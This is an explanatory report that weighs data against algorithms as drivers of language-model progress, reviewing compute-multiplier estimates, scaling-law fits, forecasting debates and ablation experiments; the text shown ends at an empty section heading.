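# Data or algorithms: how to measure what drives AI progress, and what the public evidence shows

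## The question and the two accounts of AI progress

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of examples. After further training, it can answer questions, write code or carry out tasks. Its abilities depend on three inputs. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that developers spend on training. Algorithms are the methods they use, including the network's architecture, the procedure that adjusts its parameters, and many smaller choices. Data is the material the model learns from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science for policymakers, reports that training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, algorithmic efficiency two- to sixfold, and the size of training datasets about 2.5-fold.

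These rates overlap. Researchers usually approximate training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the compute figure already includes extra data. A *better* dataset of the same size doesn't change that figure, but it makes the model perform better than its compute would predict. Forecasters commonly label all progress not explained by compute "algorithmic progress", which then includes improvements in data quality. For example, the *International AI Safety Report* cites GPT-5 as a case of algorithmic efficiency, because OpenAI likely trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5 and it still scores higher on several benchmarks (standard tests), including a set of PhD-level science questions. The comparison would look the same if GPT-5 had GPT-4.5's architecture and better training examples.

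Researchers have tried to separate all three inputs before. *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, divided the gains of a hundred image-recognition models among algorithms, compute and data. Studies of language models have kept the two-way split. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter now acknowledges that "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer. It uses the broader term "software progress" for any reduction in the training compute needed for a given level of ability, whether from better algorithms or better data.

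The distinction matters because algorithms and data differ in how widely they improve a model. A better training procedure tends to help a model with everything it learns. A thousand expert-written tax problems help it with tax, and with other work only to the extent that what it learns from them carries over, which is called transfer.

### The compute multiplier

Papers usually measure software progress with the compute multiplier, also called compute-equivalent gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the function *f*(*C*) such that training with the new method on compute *C*/*f*(*C*) matches the performance of the old method on compute *C*.

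Suppose the old method needs 10²¹ FLOP to reach 60% on some test and the new one needs 10²⁰. Then *f*(10²¹) = 10. The value can differ at other compute levels. If the old method needs 10²³ FLOP to reach 75% and the new one needs 2 × 10²¹, then *f*(10²³) = 50, and the improvement is a scale-dependent gain. A single multiplier is therefore incomplete without a compute level.

The "new method" can just as well be a new corpus, the text on which developers pre-train a model. The model recipe is everything else in training except the amount of compute, such as the architecture, optimizer, initialization and learning-rate schedule. In the example, if the two effects simply multiply, the tenfold gain might combine a fivefold improvement from the recipe with a twofold improvement from the corpus, or the reverse. To find out, somebody has to change one and hold the other fixed.

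The answer also depends on what counts as matching performance. Gundlach and colleagues use validation loss, a model's average error in predicting held-out text. Training on a large set of worked algebra problems could raise a model's math score a good deal while barely changing its loss on ordinary web pages, so a study based on loss may attribute much less progress to data than one based on math tests. Loss can also mislead when comparing training corpora, because it is comparable only between models tested on the same text, and a corpus that resembles that text has an advantage. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment that varied both recipe and corpus, therefore scored its models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, even though this made the results noisier.

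### Millidge's account: progress as better-aimed data

In August 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in an essay that much of what forecasters had been calling algorithmic progress was progress in data. Specifically, Millidge meant that training material had come to resemble more closely the tasks on which people judge models. Millidge presents this as a fairly confident view based on experience in the field and offers no detailed evidence for it.

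Millidge lists only a few algorithmic advances that have had a large effect in recent years. The top two are reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model attempts problems and an automatic grader marks the results, and mid-training, a stage of more selective training after most of pre-training. Both depend heavily on having the right datasets. The rest are refinements to normalization, to how work is routed among parts of a network, and perhaps to the optimizer. Millidge thinks better data has a much larger effect than most of these refinements.

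The essay mainly compares Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, with Qwen3, which Alibaba released in 2025. Their architectures and training setups are nearly the same, but Qwen3 is far more capable. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3's training data included large amounts of synthetic math, code and multiple-choice questions, much of it close in form to the benchmarks. Llama 2 may well retain more about obscure web content, such as forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. Millidge compares the improvement to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the twentieth century.

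This comparison is good evidence that architecture did not make the difference, but weaker evidence that targeting did. Qwen3's corpus was also bigger, as Millidge says, and training a model of a given size on more tokens takes more compute, so some of the gap is due to scale.

The Epoch AI essay reaches a similar view, partly by comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If software progress is about tenfold a year, the essay's best guess, DeepSeek-V3 should be roughly a million times more efficient, but the visible changes in architecture seem much too small to explain that. The author thinks data is a large part of the explanation, and notes that models kept improving over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. He is not fully persuaded, though, because some studies tried to exclude models trained on synthetic data or on other models' outputs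 and still found very fast progress. Scale-dependent gains could also explain part of the difference, since an old invention such as the Transformer (the architecture behind nearly all current language models) may improve efficiency more as training runs grow.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) applies the split to a single case. Nanochat, a small open project, matches GPT-2 on a suite of reasoning and knowledge tests after about $73 of training. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost roughly $43,000, about 600 times as much. The essay suggests a factor of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for hardware-specific engineering and 8 for data. The author chose these factors to multiply to exactly 600, so they are a plausibility check, and 8 for algorithms and 5 for data could also be defended.

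Millidge compares current AI training to the expert systems of the 1980s, with examples in place of rules. In that era, companies interviewed specialists and wrote their reasoning into programs as rules. AI companies now pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers, and pay contractors to build replicas of websites and office software in which models can practice. Millidge argues that if models need this much coaching, they still lack the central ability to learn that a general intelligence would have. Millidge expects that covering every human skill this way would take a very long time, cost an enormous amount and probably not lead to superintelligence, but acknowledges that genuine algorithmic progress had started to pick up by 2025, with reinforcement learning and some bolder changes to architecture.

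*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) quotes Millidge and turns the argument into a dilemma. If models will soon learn on the job, training them in Excel beforehand is pointless, and if they won't, human-level AI is not close. The essay grants that for skills such as using browsers and terminals, it is more efficient to train a model once, centrally, than again for every customer. But it argues that most jobs consist largely of skills peculiar to one workplace. Its example is a biologist who has to judge whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. Engineers could train a classifier for that, but they would need another for the next laboratory's slides and another for the next small task. On this view, human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training pipeline for each thing they do.

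### The rival account: a pipeline that keeps running

A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum with many AI researchers among its members, accepted the claim about data in Millidge's essay but denied that it was a reason to expect slow progress. The commenter described a cycle in which AI companies find an economically valuable skill that models lack, build data or practice environments to teach it, use these in the next big training run, and repeat. This process would learn far less efficiently than a human brain, but the commenter thought it might still automate most jobs within a decade or so and then go on to automate new ones.

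The commenter added reasons to think the cycle would speed up. Models already show some transfer. For example, Anthropic's Claude was getting better at playing Pokémon, apparently without having trained on it. With enough varied training, each new skill might need less data than the last, until a few examples are enough. AI also helps to write the pipeline's software, so each turn of the cycle should take less work. And if the approach falls short of general intelligence, it may still speed up AI research enough to produce a better approach within years. The commenter gave this account substantial weight but did not claim to know which account was right.

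So the two sides mostly agree about what had happened up to 2025, but disagree about whether the next skill will take fewer resources to add than the last one. The Pokémon example is weak evidence because outsiders cannot check what Claude trained on. Another participant doubted that a model able to complete tasks could therefore do a job. They argued that a long project is more than a set of tasks, and that models that complete many long tasks might still be unable to replace a manager.

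Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) makes a fuller optimistic case from a different starting point. It concedes that transfer from reinforcement learning still seems fairly limited, but distinguishes trained networks from learning algorithms. A network that has learned chess is poor at Go, but AlphaZero, a single learning algorithm, mastered both. Forethought argues that if AI systems automate AI research and find an algorithm that learns from as few examples as people do, training will no longer require millions of examples of every job. *Thoughts on AI progress* had already argued that a company confident in this kind of plan would not need to teach its models PowerPoint. It called the plan implausible because systems that lack a child's capacity to learn would have to invent the algorithm for learning.

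### What the two sides wanted measured

Millidge proposed training a frontier recipe from 2022 and one from 2025, each on corpora from both years, with compute held fixed, to see where the gains come from. Removing or swapping one ingredient is called an ablation, and training every combination makes it a crossed design. Millidge bet that the datasets would account for more of the gains than the recipes. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* has since run a small-scale version of the test, in which data did account for more.

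The LessWrong commenter asked for estimates of what it would cost to give every major job in the economy the treatment that math and coding now get, and how fast that cost will fall as AI takes over parts of the work. The commenter also asked how far training already transfers, and whether it transfers further as models grow and their training becomes more varied or the effect has leveled off. The commenter expected these last questions to be hard to answer because companies say little about their training data. People who otherwise disagree also want transfer measured. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra asked whether training on games, code and simulations might carry over to fields where data is hard to collect. Arvind Narayanan, who thinks learning inside real organizations sets the pace, agreed that this was the thing to watch.

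Millidge's account implies uneven progress, fast where companies can buy or generate good examples and slow elsewhere, with broad automation a long way off. The pipeline account implies that the date of broad automation depends on spending and the falling cost of each new skill, and could be early. A large role for data does not by itself favor late dates. The Epoch AI essay points out that progress through better practice environments might not require ever-larger training runs, which would make a rapid feedback loop easier. Forethought argues that companies have so far raised data quality mostly by drawing on human expertise, and that once AI surpasses the best humans, it will have to create better examples itself. Forethought expects this to slow progress without stopping it from accelerating. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro just one more RL scale* (2025) argues that better environments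 already drove a substantial part of the progress of late 2024 and 2025, so a forecaster who extends that trend and adds a further jump for future environments risks counting the same gain twice.

### Cases that fit neither heading

Synthetic data is training text that a model writes. It is a kind of data, but a better way to generate it is an algorithmic advance. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned entirely from games it played against itself, and few people would call that progress in data.

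Distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a usually stronger "teacher", also raises the question of whether to count the teacher's training compute. The Epoch AI essay cites DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for 3% of the training compute. The compute multiplier is about 33 if only the student's training is counted, but including the teacher's brings the total to 103% of BERT's compute, for slightly less ability. Distillation can reproduce an existing level of ability with little additional compute, but the *International AI Safety Report* notes that it cannot directly push the best models further, because it needs an existing teacher.

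In reinforcement learning (RL), data and algorithms depend on each other. An RL task is a problem with an automatic grader, and an RL environment is the simulated software or setting in which the model attempts it. A model learns little from such tasks without a training method like reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which in turn requires tasks to train on. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* classifies expert-written examples, synthetic data and distillation as data, but treats RLVR separately as a change that is not well described in terms of efficiency.

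This report classifies a change by what an experimenter would have to swap to make it. Changes to the examples or tasks a model learns from count as data, even if an algorithm produced them, while changes to how the model learns from given examples count as part of the recipe.

| Case | Why it is ambiguous | Heading |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered web text | Software does the selecting | Data |
| Synthetic text | Its quality depends on the generating method | Data |
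| Distillation | The student's compute figure omits the teacher | Data, with the teacher's compute noted |
| RL tasks and environments | They need a method that can learn from them | Data |
| RLVR as a training method | It needs graded tasks | Recipe |
| Ratio of parameters to training tokens | It sets how much text the model reads | Recipe |

The rule cannot divide a gain between recipe and data if the gain requires changes to both. If a new RL method and new tasks raise a score only when used together, the gain is an interaction between the two, and assigning it to either one would be arbitrary.

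## Statistical estimates from the record of past models

Running Millidge's test at the scale of current models would require training several of them just for the comparison. Most estimates of software progress instead use models that companies and universities had already trained. For each model, a researcher needs a release date, a score, and either the training compute or the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. The rate of software progress is how fast the compute needed to reach a given score falls over time. This approach is cheap and covers more than a decade, but most of the datasets record only how much text each model was trained on, not what kind.

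### The least compute that reaches a fixed score

The simplest method is to pick a score, find each model that reached it with less compute than any model before, and draw a line through those points. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown used this method for image recognition. They re-implemented 15 open-source models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012, had fallen by a factor of 44, halving every 16 months.

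The answer depends a lot on the score chosen. Early models can reach an easy score with somewhat more compute, which makes software seem to matter little, but they might have needed an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one, which makes software seem to explain nearly everything. Epoch AI's image-recognition study found that the estimated pace could vary about tenfold between an easy and a difficult threshold. Fitting an equation to all the models avoids having to choose a score, because the fit in effect averages over many. But as *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out, such a fit needs a lot of data and assumes a scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly true.

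### The augmented scaling law

The best-known fit of this kind for language models is by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers had derived from controlled training runs:

L = E + A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ

Here L is the model's loss, N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in its training text. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. The other two terms are the extra loss from a finite model and a finite dataset, and the exponents α and β set how quickly each term shrinks as N or D grows.

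The law describes one architecture at one time. To let software improve, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow with the publication date. If t is the number of years since some reference date, the equation becomes

L = E + A / (N·eᵖᵗ)ᵅ + B / (D·eᵈᵗ)ᵝ

The new constants are p, the yearly growth in parameter efficiency, and d, the yearly growth in data efficiency. For example, if d is 0.7, a model published a year later performs as if it had trained on twice as much text. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the two gains multiply, and the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of eᵖ⁺ᵈ each year.

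The researchers collected over 400 models, mostly from about 200 papers, and had the necessary information for 231 of them, published between 2012 and 2023. The loss figures come from two collections of Wikipedia text and from the Penn Treebank, an older collection long used for testing. To keep a few papers from dominating, the main analysis uses at most three models from each, which removes about 50 of the 231. The researchers then compared about 90 variants of the equation by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. Their preferred variant has an R² of about 0.91 on the held-out models, so it accounts for about 91% of the variation in their loss. It drops E, which they could not estimate well from such noisy data.

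In their main estimate, Ho and colleagues find that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 90% interval of roughly 2 to 22 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 3 a year, with an interval from about 1.5 to 64. They are skeptical of the fastest rates in that interval. Their preferred variant on its own gives a halving time of 6.1 months, compared with 8.4 in the preprint. As a check, they tracked the least compute that reached two fixed levels of loss and found halving times of 11.7 and 16.6 months, or about 2× and 1.7× a year.

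Much of the uncertainty arises because later models were both larger and built with newer methods, so a wide range of combinations of compute and software gains fits the record about equally well. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total software gain of about 22,000×, compared with a roughly millionfold increase in compute. But Ho and colleagues observed no gain as large as 10,000× between models in their sample, and the extrapolation leaves out gains that depend on scale.

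### Later estimates, mostly from benchmarks

Predicting Wikipedia text is very different from what people now want models to do. Benchmarks are closer, but they quickly stop distinguishing between models as scores approach the maximum. To get around this, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Each model has a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and the predicted score rises along an S-shaped curve with capability minus difficulty. They fitted these values to 1,324 scores without using dates or compute figures.

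They then related capability C to training compute F with the equation C = k·ln F + q, where the slope k is the benefit of more compute and q is what they call algorithmic quality. They estimated k within three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each generation share their algorithms and data, and found an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, excluding distilled ones, q rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

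The result is very sensitive to k. Llama 2 alone gives 4× a year and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20×, while the range across the three generations is 1× to 50×. If extra compute adds less capability, software has to account for more of the observed improvement. The rate also rises, to about 9×, if the trend follows the models with the highest q instead of those with the highest capability.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) applied a similar approach to time horizon, a measure used by the evaluation organization METR. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take people. If the horizon is a power law in effective compute, its growth rate equals a slope times the sum of the growth rates of compute and software. The paper estimated the slope by comparing models of different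 sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Given this slope, the observed growth in horizon and compute implies software growth of about 3.5× a year. A single slope fitted the 30 data points fairly well, although the gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models. Epoch AI lists this estimate with an interval of 2× to 40×.

The highest figures come from the fixed-score method. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, applied it to models from 2023 to 2025, using an index that averages ten benchmarks. Scher distinguishes catch-up, which is how fast the training compute needed to reach an already demonstrated ability falls, from frontier progress, which is how much software improvements would raise the best models' abilities. Catch-up may be faster, partly because of distillation and synthetic data.

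Scher found one slope for each of a dozen score levels. The slopes ranged from about 2× to 30,000× a year, with a median of 16× and a subjectively weighted average of nearly 60×. The steepest is extrapolated from less than seven months of data, since models first reached that score level in February 2025 and the last point on the line is from September 2025. In a more extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the training compute. Repeating that every month for a year would give an improvement of 5¹², or about 240 million times.

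Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who coauthored the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 were driving Scher's results. Shah argued that their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily beat them. When Scher repeated the analysis without these two models, the weighted average fell to 44× but the median stayed at 16×, and Shah withdrew the claim. Shah still thought the method overstated catch-up, because later models are more likely to have been tuned to benchmarks and to use extra compute when answering, which training compute doesn't include. But Shah agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up. Scher expected 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

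Anson Ho, first author of both the 2024 paper and the Rosetta Stone paper, reviewed all of these estimates in the February 2026 Epoch AI essay on software progress. Ho's best guess was about 10× a year, counting all training compute, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Ho called the evidence shoddy but thought it unlikely that several approaches agreed on a rate of several times a year by coincidence. A more concrete comparison supports the lower part of that interval. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies progress of roughly 2–5× a year.

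| Estimate | Measure of ability | Central rate per year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on standard text | 3× | 1.5×–64× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined scale of 38 benchmarks | 6× | 1×–50× |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Time horizon on software tasks | 3.5× | 2×–40× |
| Scher, 2025 | Index of ten benchmarks | 20× (median slope 16×) | 2×–200× |
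| Ho's review for Epoch AI, 2026 | Judgment based on earlier estimates | 10× | 2×–50× |

These estimates are not fully independent. Epoch AI compiled much of the compute data behind them, and the two papers that use model families both include Llama 3.1. All the estimates mostly reflect pre-training, because companies publish little about the compute they use afterward.

### Why the fits cannot separate data from algorithms

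The augmented scaling law uses four measured quantities for each model: loss, parameters, tokens and date. If two models have the same parameter count, token count and date, the equation predicts the same loss on a given test, even if one was trained on textbooks and the other on spam. The time trend therefore includes improvements in data quality as well as improvements in algorithms.

If better text makes each token worth 1.5 times as much every year, and better algorithms make each token worth twice as much, effective data grows threefold a year. It also grows threefold if the text improves twofold and the algorithms 1.5-fold, or if the text does not improve and the algorithms improve threefold. The predicted loss for every model in the sample is the same in all three cases, so the fit can estimate only the product of the two improvements. Adding a thousand more models with the same four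 measurements would make that estimate more precise, but would not separate the contribution of text from that of algorithms.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge this in their list of limitations, but their term "data efficiency" is still easy to misread. In the published version, parameter efficiency contributes almost nothing, so nearly all the software progress falls under data efficiency. For example, they attribute about 50% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3 to more parameters, 26% to more tokens and 24% to data efficiency. (Shapley averaging, the method behind these shares, is discussed with the crossed experiments.) The 24% means only that later models needed fewer tokens to reach the same loss, which a better optimizer or architecture could achieve on an unchanged corpus. A reader who agrees with Millidge might mistake it for the contribution of better data.

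Even the division between data efficiency and parameter efficiency is unstable. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho reports that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gains from one to the other, while the overall rate changed much less. In Ho's view, the finding that most gains came from data efficiency is consistent with a large role for data, but is weak evidence for it.

Comparing models within a family helps separate the effect of compute from that of software. Within one generation of Llama models, the algorithms and the corpus both stay roughly fixed, so a researcher can measure the effect of compute alone. But the remaining difference between generations combines the effects of everything else that changed. In the Rosetta Stone paper, Ho and colleagues define a shared training recipe as the same "algorithms and data", so q covers both despite its name. They exclude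 distilled models, which removes one way that data can improve, but filtering and expert-written examples can still contribute to q. Scher's lines are not based on an equation, but they have the same ambiguity, because a model can set a new record for low compute through either its corpus or its algorithms.

A statistical fit can estimate the effect of a single change if the dataset records which models used it. Ho and colleagues did this for the Transformer by labeling 103 models in their dataset as Transformers and 127 as other architectures, and allowing the fit to predict a lower loss for Transformers. They estimated that, at the scale of the largest training runs, using the architecture was equivalent to multiplying compute by 9.6, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. That amounts to nearly two years of software progress. In principle, somebody could do the same for filtered text or synthetic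 math problems, but they would need to know which models trained on them.

These rates probably also include different amounts of data progress. Targeted data can raise benchmark scores while barely changing loss, so the benchmark-based estimates should include more of the gain from it than the 2024 estimate does. Most of them are higher, which fits Millidge's account, but they also cover later years and include some post-training, so the difference does not measure data's contribution. By contrast, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports only about 1.6× a year from a competition to speed up the training of a small language model, with data and model size held fixed.

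### Better laboratories and larger training runs

Even the combined rate may be biased. The augmented scaling law assigns the same software quality to all models published at the same time, which would mean that university groups had methods as good as those of Anthropic or Google. Whitfill (2025) argued in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this matters because developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work.

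Suppose that better laboratories also train on more text. The equation includes the amount of text but not the quality of the laboratory, so the fitted benefit of more text, β, is too large. The estimated rate of software progress depends on the yearly fall in loss divided by β, so it is too low. If better laboratories do use more compute, as is commonly suspected, the published rates therefore understate progress.

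The bias could also go the other way. A laboratory with better methods might have the best product without training on an enormous dataset, and a competitor with worse methods might use more data to keep up. The estimate of β would then be too small and the estimated rate too high. Whitfill could not say which pattern dominates.

To see how large the bias might be, Whitfill ran simulations using the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 paper, with the true rate of progress in data efficiency set at 45% a year. The standard method gave an estimate of 16.5% a year when the correlation between a laboratory's hidden quality and its dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much laboratories are assumed to differ, and Whitfill advises against taking the exact magnitudes too seriously.

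One piece of evidence suggests that the 2024 paper overstates the growth rate. Controlled experiments that hold the algorithms fixed put β at about 0.37, whereas the paper estimates about 0.04. If the true value is 0.37 and nothing else in the fit changes, the paper's growth rate is too high by a factor of about nine. Applied to the whole headline rate, the correction would reduce a threefold annual gain to one of about 13%, because it divides the exponential growth rate, not the multiple itself.

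Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the full factor is doubtful because the two values of β come from different equations. The equation behind the experimental value includes E, the loss that no amount of data removes, while the preferred fit in the 2024 paper drops it. Without E, a given increase in data seems to lower the loss by a smaller proportion, which makes β smaller. The yearly improvement also looks proportionally smaller, so part of the error should cancel when that improvement is divided by β. The 2024 paper attributes its low value to the scale of the models in its sample. A substantial overstatement remains possible, but the gap between 0.37 and 0.04 does not show how large it is.

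### Studies that record data choices

A more direct way to look for the effect of data is to include the makeup of each model's training data in the analysis. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) did this for 92 openly available models from 2019 to 2024, which ranged from 11 million to 110 billion parameters and had undergone only pre-training. For each model, they recorded its size, number of training tokens and architectural details, such as the type of normalization and the way the network represents word order. They also recorded the shares of web pages, code, books, reference works and academic writing in its training corpus.

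Many developers had not published those shares, so Liu and colleagues estimated them. They had each model generate 5,000 to 10,000 passages from an empty prompt and used another language model to sort the passages by type, on the assumption that a model's unprompted text resembles its training data. Where they could check the method against a known corpus, it worked well for broad categories (the correlation for web text was 0.92) and less well for finer features of style.

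They then trained a regression based on decision trees to predict scores on 12 benchmarks, first from parameters and tokens alone and then with the other features added. Adding these features reduced the prediction error on every benchmark, by about 3% on a math test and 28% on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. On HumanEval, a coding test, the average error fell from 8.1 to 6.9 percentage points.

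Apart from scale, the features that mattered most concerned data. A larger share of code in the corpus was associated with better coding scores but, above roughly 20–25%, with worse scores on language tasks. A share of 15–25% seemed to be a reasonable compromise. Models that generated more web-like text did worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Architectural choices unrelated to size had minor effects. After a correction for publication bias, the three largest effects were about 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points of accuracy.

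Liu and colleagues also trained 460-million-parameter models on different mixtures of text. The results largely agreed with the regression's findings about code, but the agreement was less clear for web text and truthfulness. This makes it more plausible that the associations are causal, though the runs were short and tested only data choices.

The study's results favor data over architecture, but its sample limits how much architecture could matter. It includes only dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token. It excludes older recurrent networks and mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3, which use only some of their parameters for each token. It also provides little evidence about optimizers. A 28% reduction in prediction error does not mean that data and architecture account for 28% of progress. Converting it to a compute multiplier would require knowing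 how much extra compute an older model needs to reach the same score.

In the discussion under *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a commenter compared three model families: DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, and Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, both from 2023. Each family contains models of several sizes trained in the same way. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short passage, Gopher reached the same scores as the other two with about a tenth of the compute. The commenter said that none of the three used distillation or text aimed at the benchmark, and offered the gap as an example of a large compute multiplier that came from neither.

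The essay's author replied that the corpora were very different. Pythia and Cerebras-GPT both trained on the Pile, a public collection with about 100 gigabytes of books. DeepMind's private corpus had 2.1 terabytes of books, about 20 times as much, and a large news archive. The author thought this difference could explain the gap, but so could unpublished methods or better-tuned settings at DeepMind.

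The oldest family was the most efficient, which is evidence against a steady improvement in algorithms. If algorithms had improved 3× a year, the 2023 models should have needed several times less compute than Gopher, but they needed about ten times more. This is the kind of difference between laboratories that Whitfill had in mind. The two families trained on the same corpus came from different developers, yet both fell about equally far behind Gopher, which was trained on a different one. This suggests that data explains the gap, but only weakly, since DeepMind's methods also differed from theirs. Training a model with Gopher's recipe on the Pile, or with Pythia's on DeepMind's books and news, would show how much of the tenfold gap comes from data and how much from methods.

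## Experiments that change the algorithm and keep the data fixed

In a controlled experiment, researchers can change the training recipe and keep the corpus the same, so they don't have to guess what was in a dataset such as DeepMind's book collection. Gundlach and colleagues trained old and new designs on text from C4, a public collection of web pages, and compared how much compute each needed to reach the same validation loss. They wanted to see how much particular inventions contributed to the 22,000× software gain that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated from published models.

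### Removing one component at a time

The first experiments are ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, about a thirtieth the size of the smallest GPT-2. In each one, the researchers replaced one modern component with an older counterpart, retuned the learning rate (the size of the training steps), and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

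| Modern component | Its job | Older counterpart | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization before attention | Keeps internal signals at a steady size | Normalization afterward | 1.87× |
| AdamW | Optimizer that adapts the step size for each parameter | SGD, with one step size for all | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding | Represents the order of the tokens | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU | Nonlinear step inside each layer | GELU | 1.17× |
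| Cosine schedule | Lowers the learning rate during training | Other schedules | Under 1.05× |

Multiplying these figures overstates what the components do together. When the researchers reverted everything in the table except the optimizer, they had a "Retro" Transformer close to the 2017 original. The separate efficiency gains multiply to 3.55×, but the measured gain from the Retro to the modern Transformer was only 1.33×. They found a similar shortfall when they started from an LSTM, the type of recurrent network that was standard in language modeling before the Transformer. The separate gains multiply to 21.7×, but the measured gain from the LSTM to the modern Transformer was 7.9×.

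Gundlach and colleagues suggest an analogy with cars. A Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the rest of the car no longer suits it. Someone who tested each modern part by swapping in the old one would credit several parts with the same improvement. But the size of the shortfall depends on the method. The 1.33× comes from curves fitted to many runs, while individual training runs give 2.7×, which is much closer to the prediction. For the step from the LSTM, individual runs give 5.9×, which still leaves a large shortfall.

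A common way to estimate the algorithmic share of progress is to list inventions, look up the gain reported for each, and multiply the gains. If gains overlap this much, this method will overestimate the contribution of algorithms and underestimate that of data.

The ablations leave out some inventions that are hard to test in tiny models. Gundlach and colleagues credit mixture-of-experts designs with up to 2×, based on other papers. They also cite a finding that an inefficient tokenizer (the tool that splits text into tokens) can raise training costs by 68%, but they leave tokenizers out of the total. They can account for less than 100× at small scales, far short of 22,000×. The recipes in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, which ran at somewhat larger scales, also improved by only 3.7× between 2019 and 2025.

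### A gap that grows with compute

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already argued from earlier results that the Transformer's advantage appears mainly at high compute, and suggested that it could exceed 50×. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and tuning the learning rate separately for each design. They then took the lowest loss each design reached at each level of compute and fitted the curve

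L = 1.9 + A / Cᵅ

C is training compute, and 1.9 is their estimate of the irreducible loss (E in the Chinchilla law). The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.093 for the modern Transformer.

Because of the small difference between 0.067 and 0.093, the Transformer's advantage nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. Setting the two losses equal and solving for compute gives a multiplier proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute. The advantage is 7.9× at a loss of 5.3, which the LSTM reaches with about 10¹⁶ FLOP, and 26× at a loss of 4.4, which it reaches with about 10¹⁸ FLOP.

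The benefit of most of the other changes doesn't grow with compute. The curves for the Retro and modern Transformers are nearly parallel, as are those for the two optimizers, so these benefits stay roughly constant. Some gains shrink. Wen, Hall and Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, carefully tuned ten optimizers and found that the best newer optimizer was 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

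Researchers disagree about whether further changes in the exponent are likely. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that general properties of current language models fix the exponents, so that improvements to data or architecture change only the coefficient (A in the equation above). The nearly parallel Transformer curves fit this view. But Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, report that models that grow during training improve faster with compute than ordinary Transformers. One of their models matched a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on a set of benchmarks with about a twentieth of the compute. Architecture probably doesn't explain all of that difference, because OpenAI never released GPT-3's corpus and the newer model must have trained on different text.

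### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

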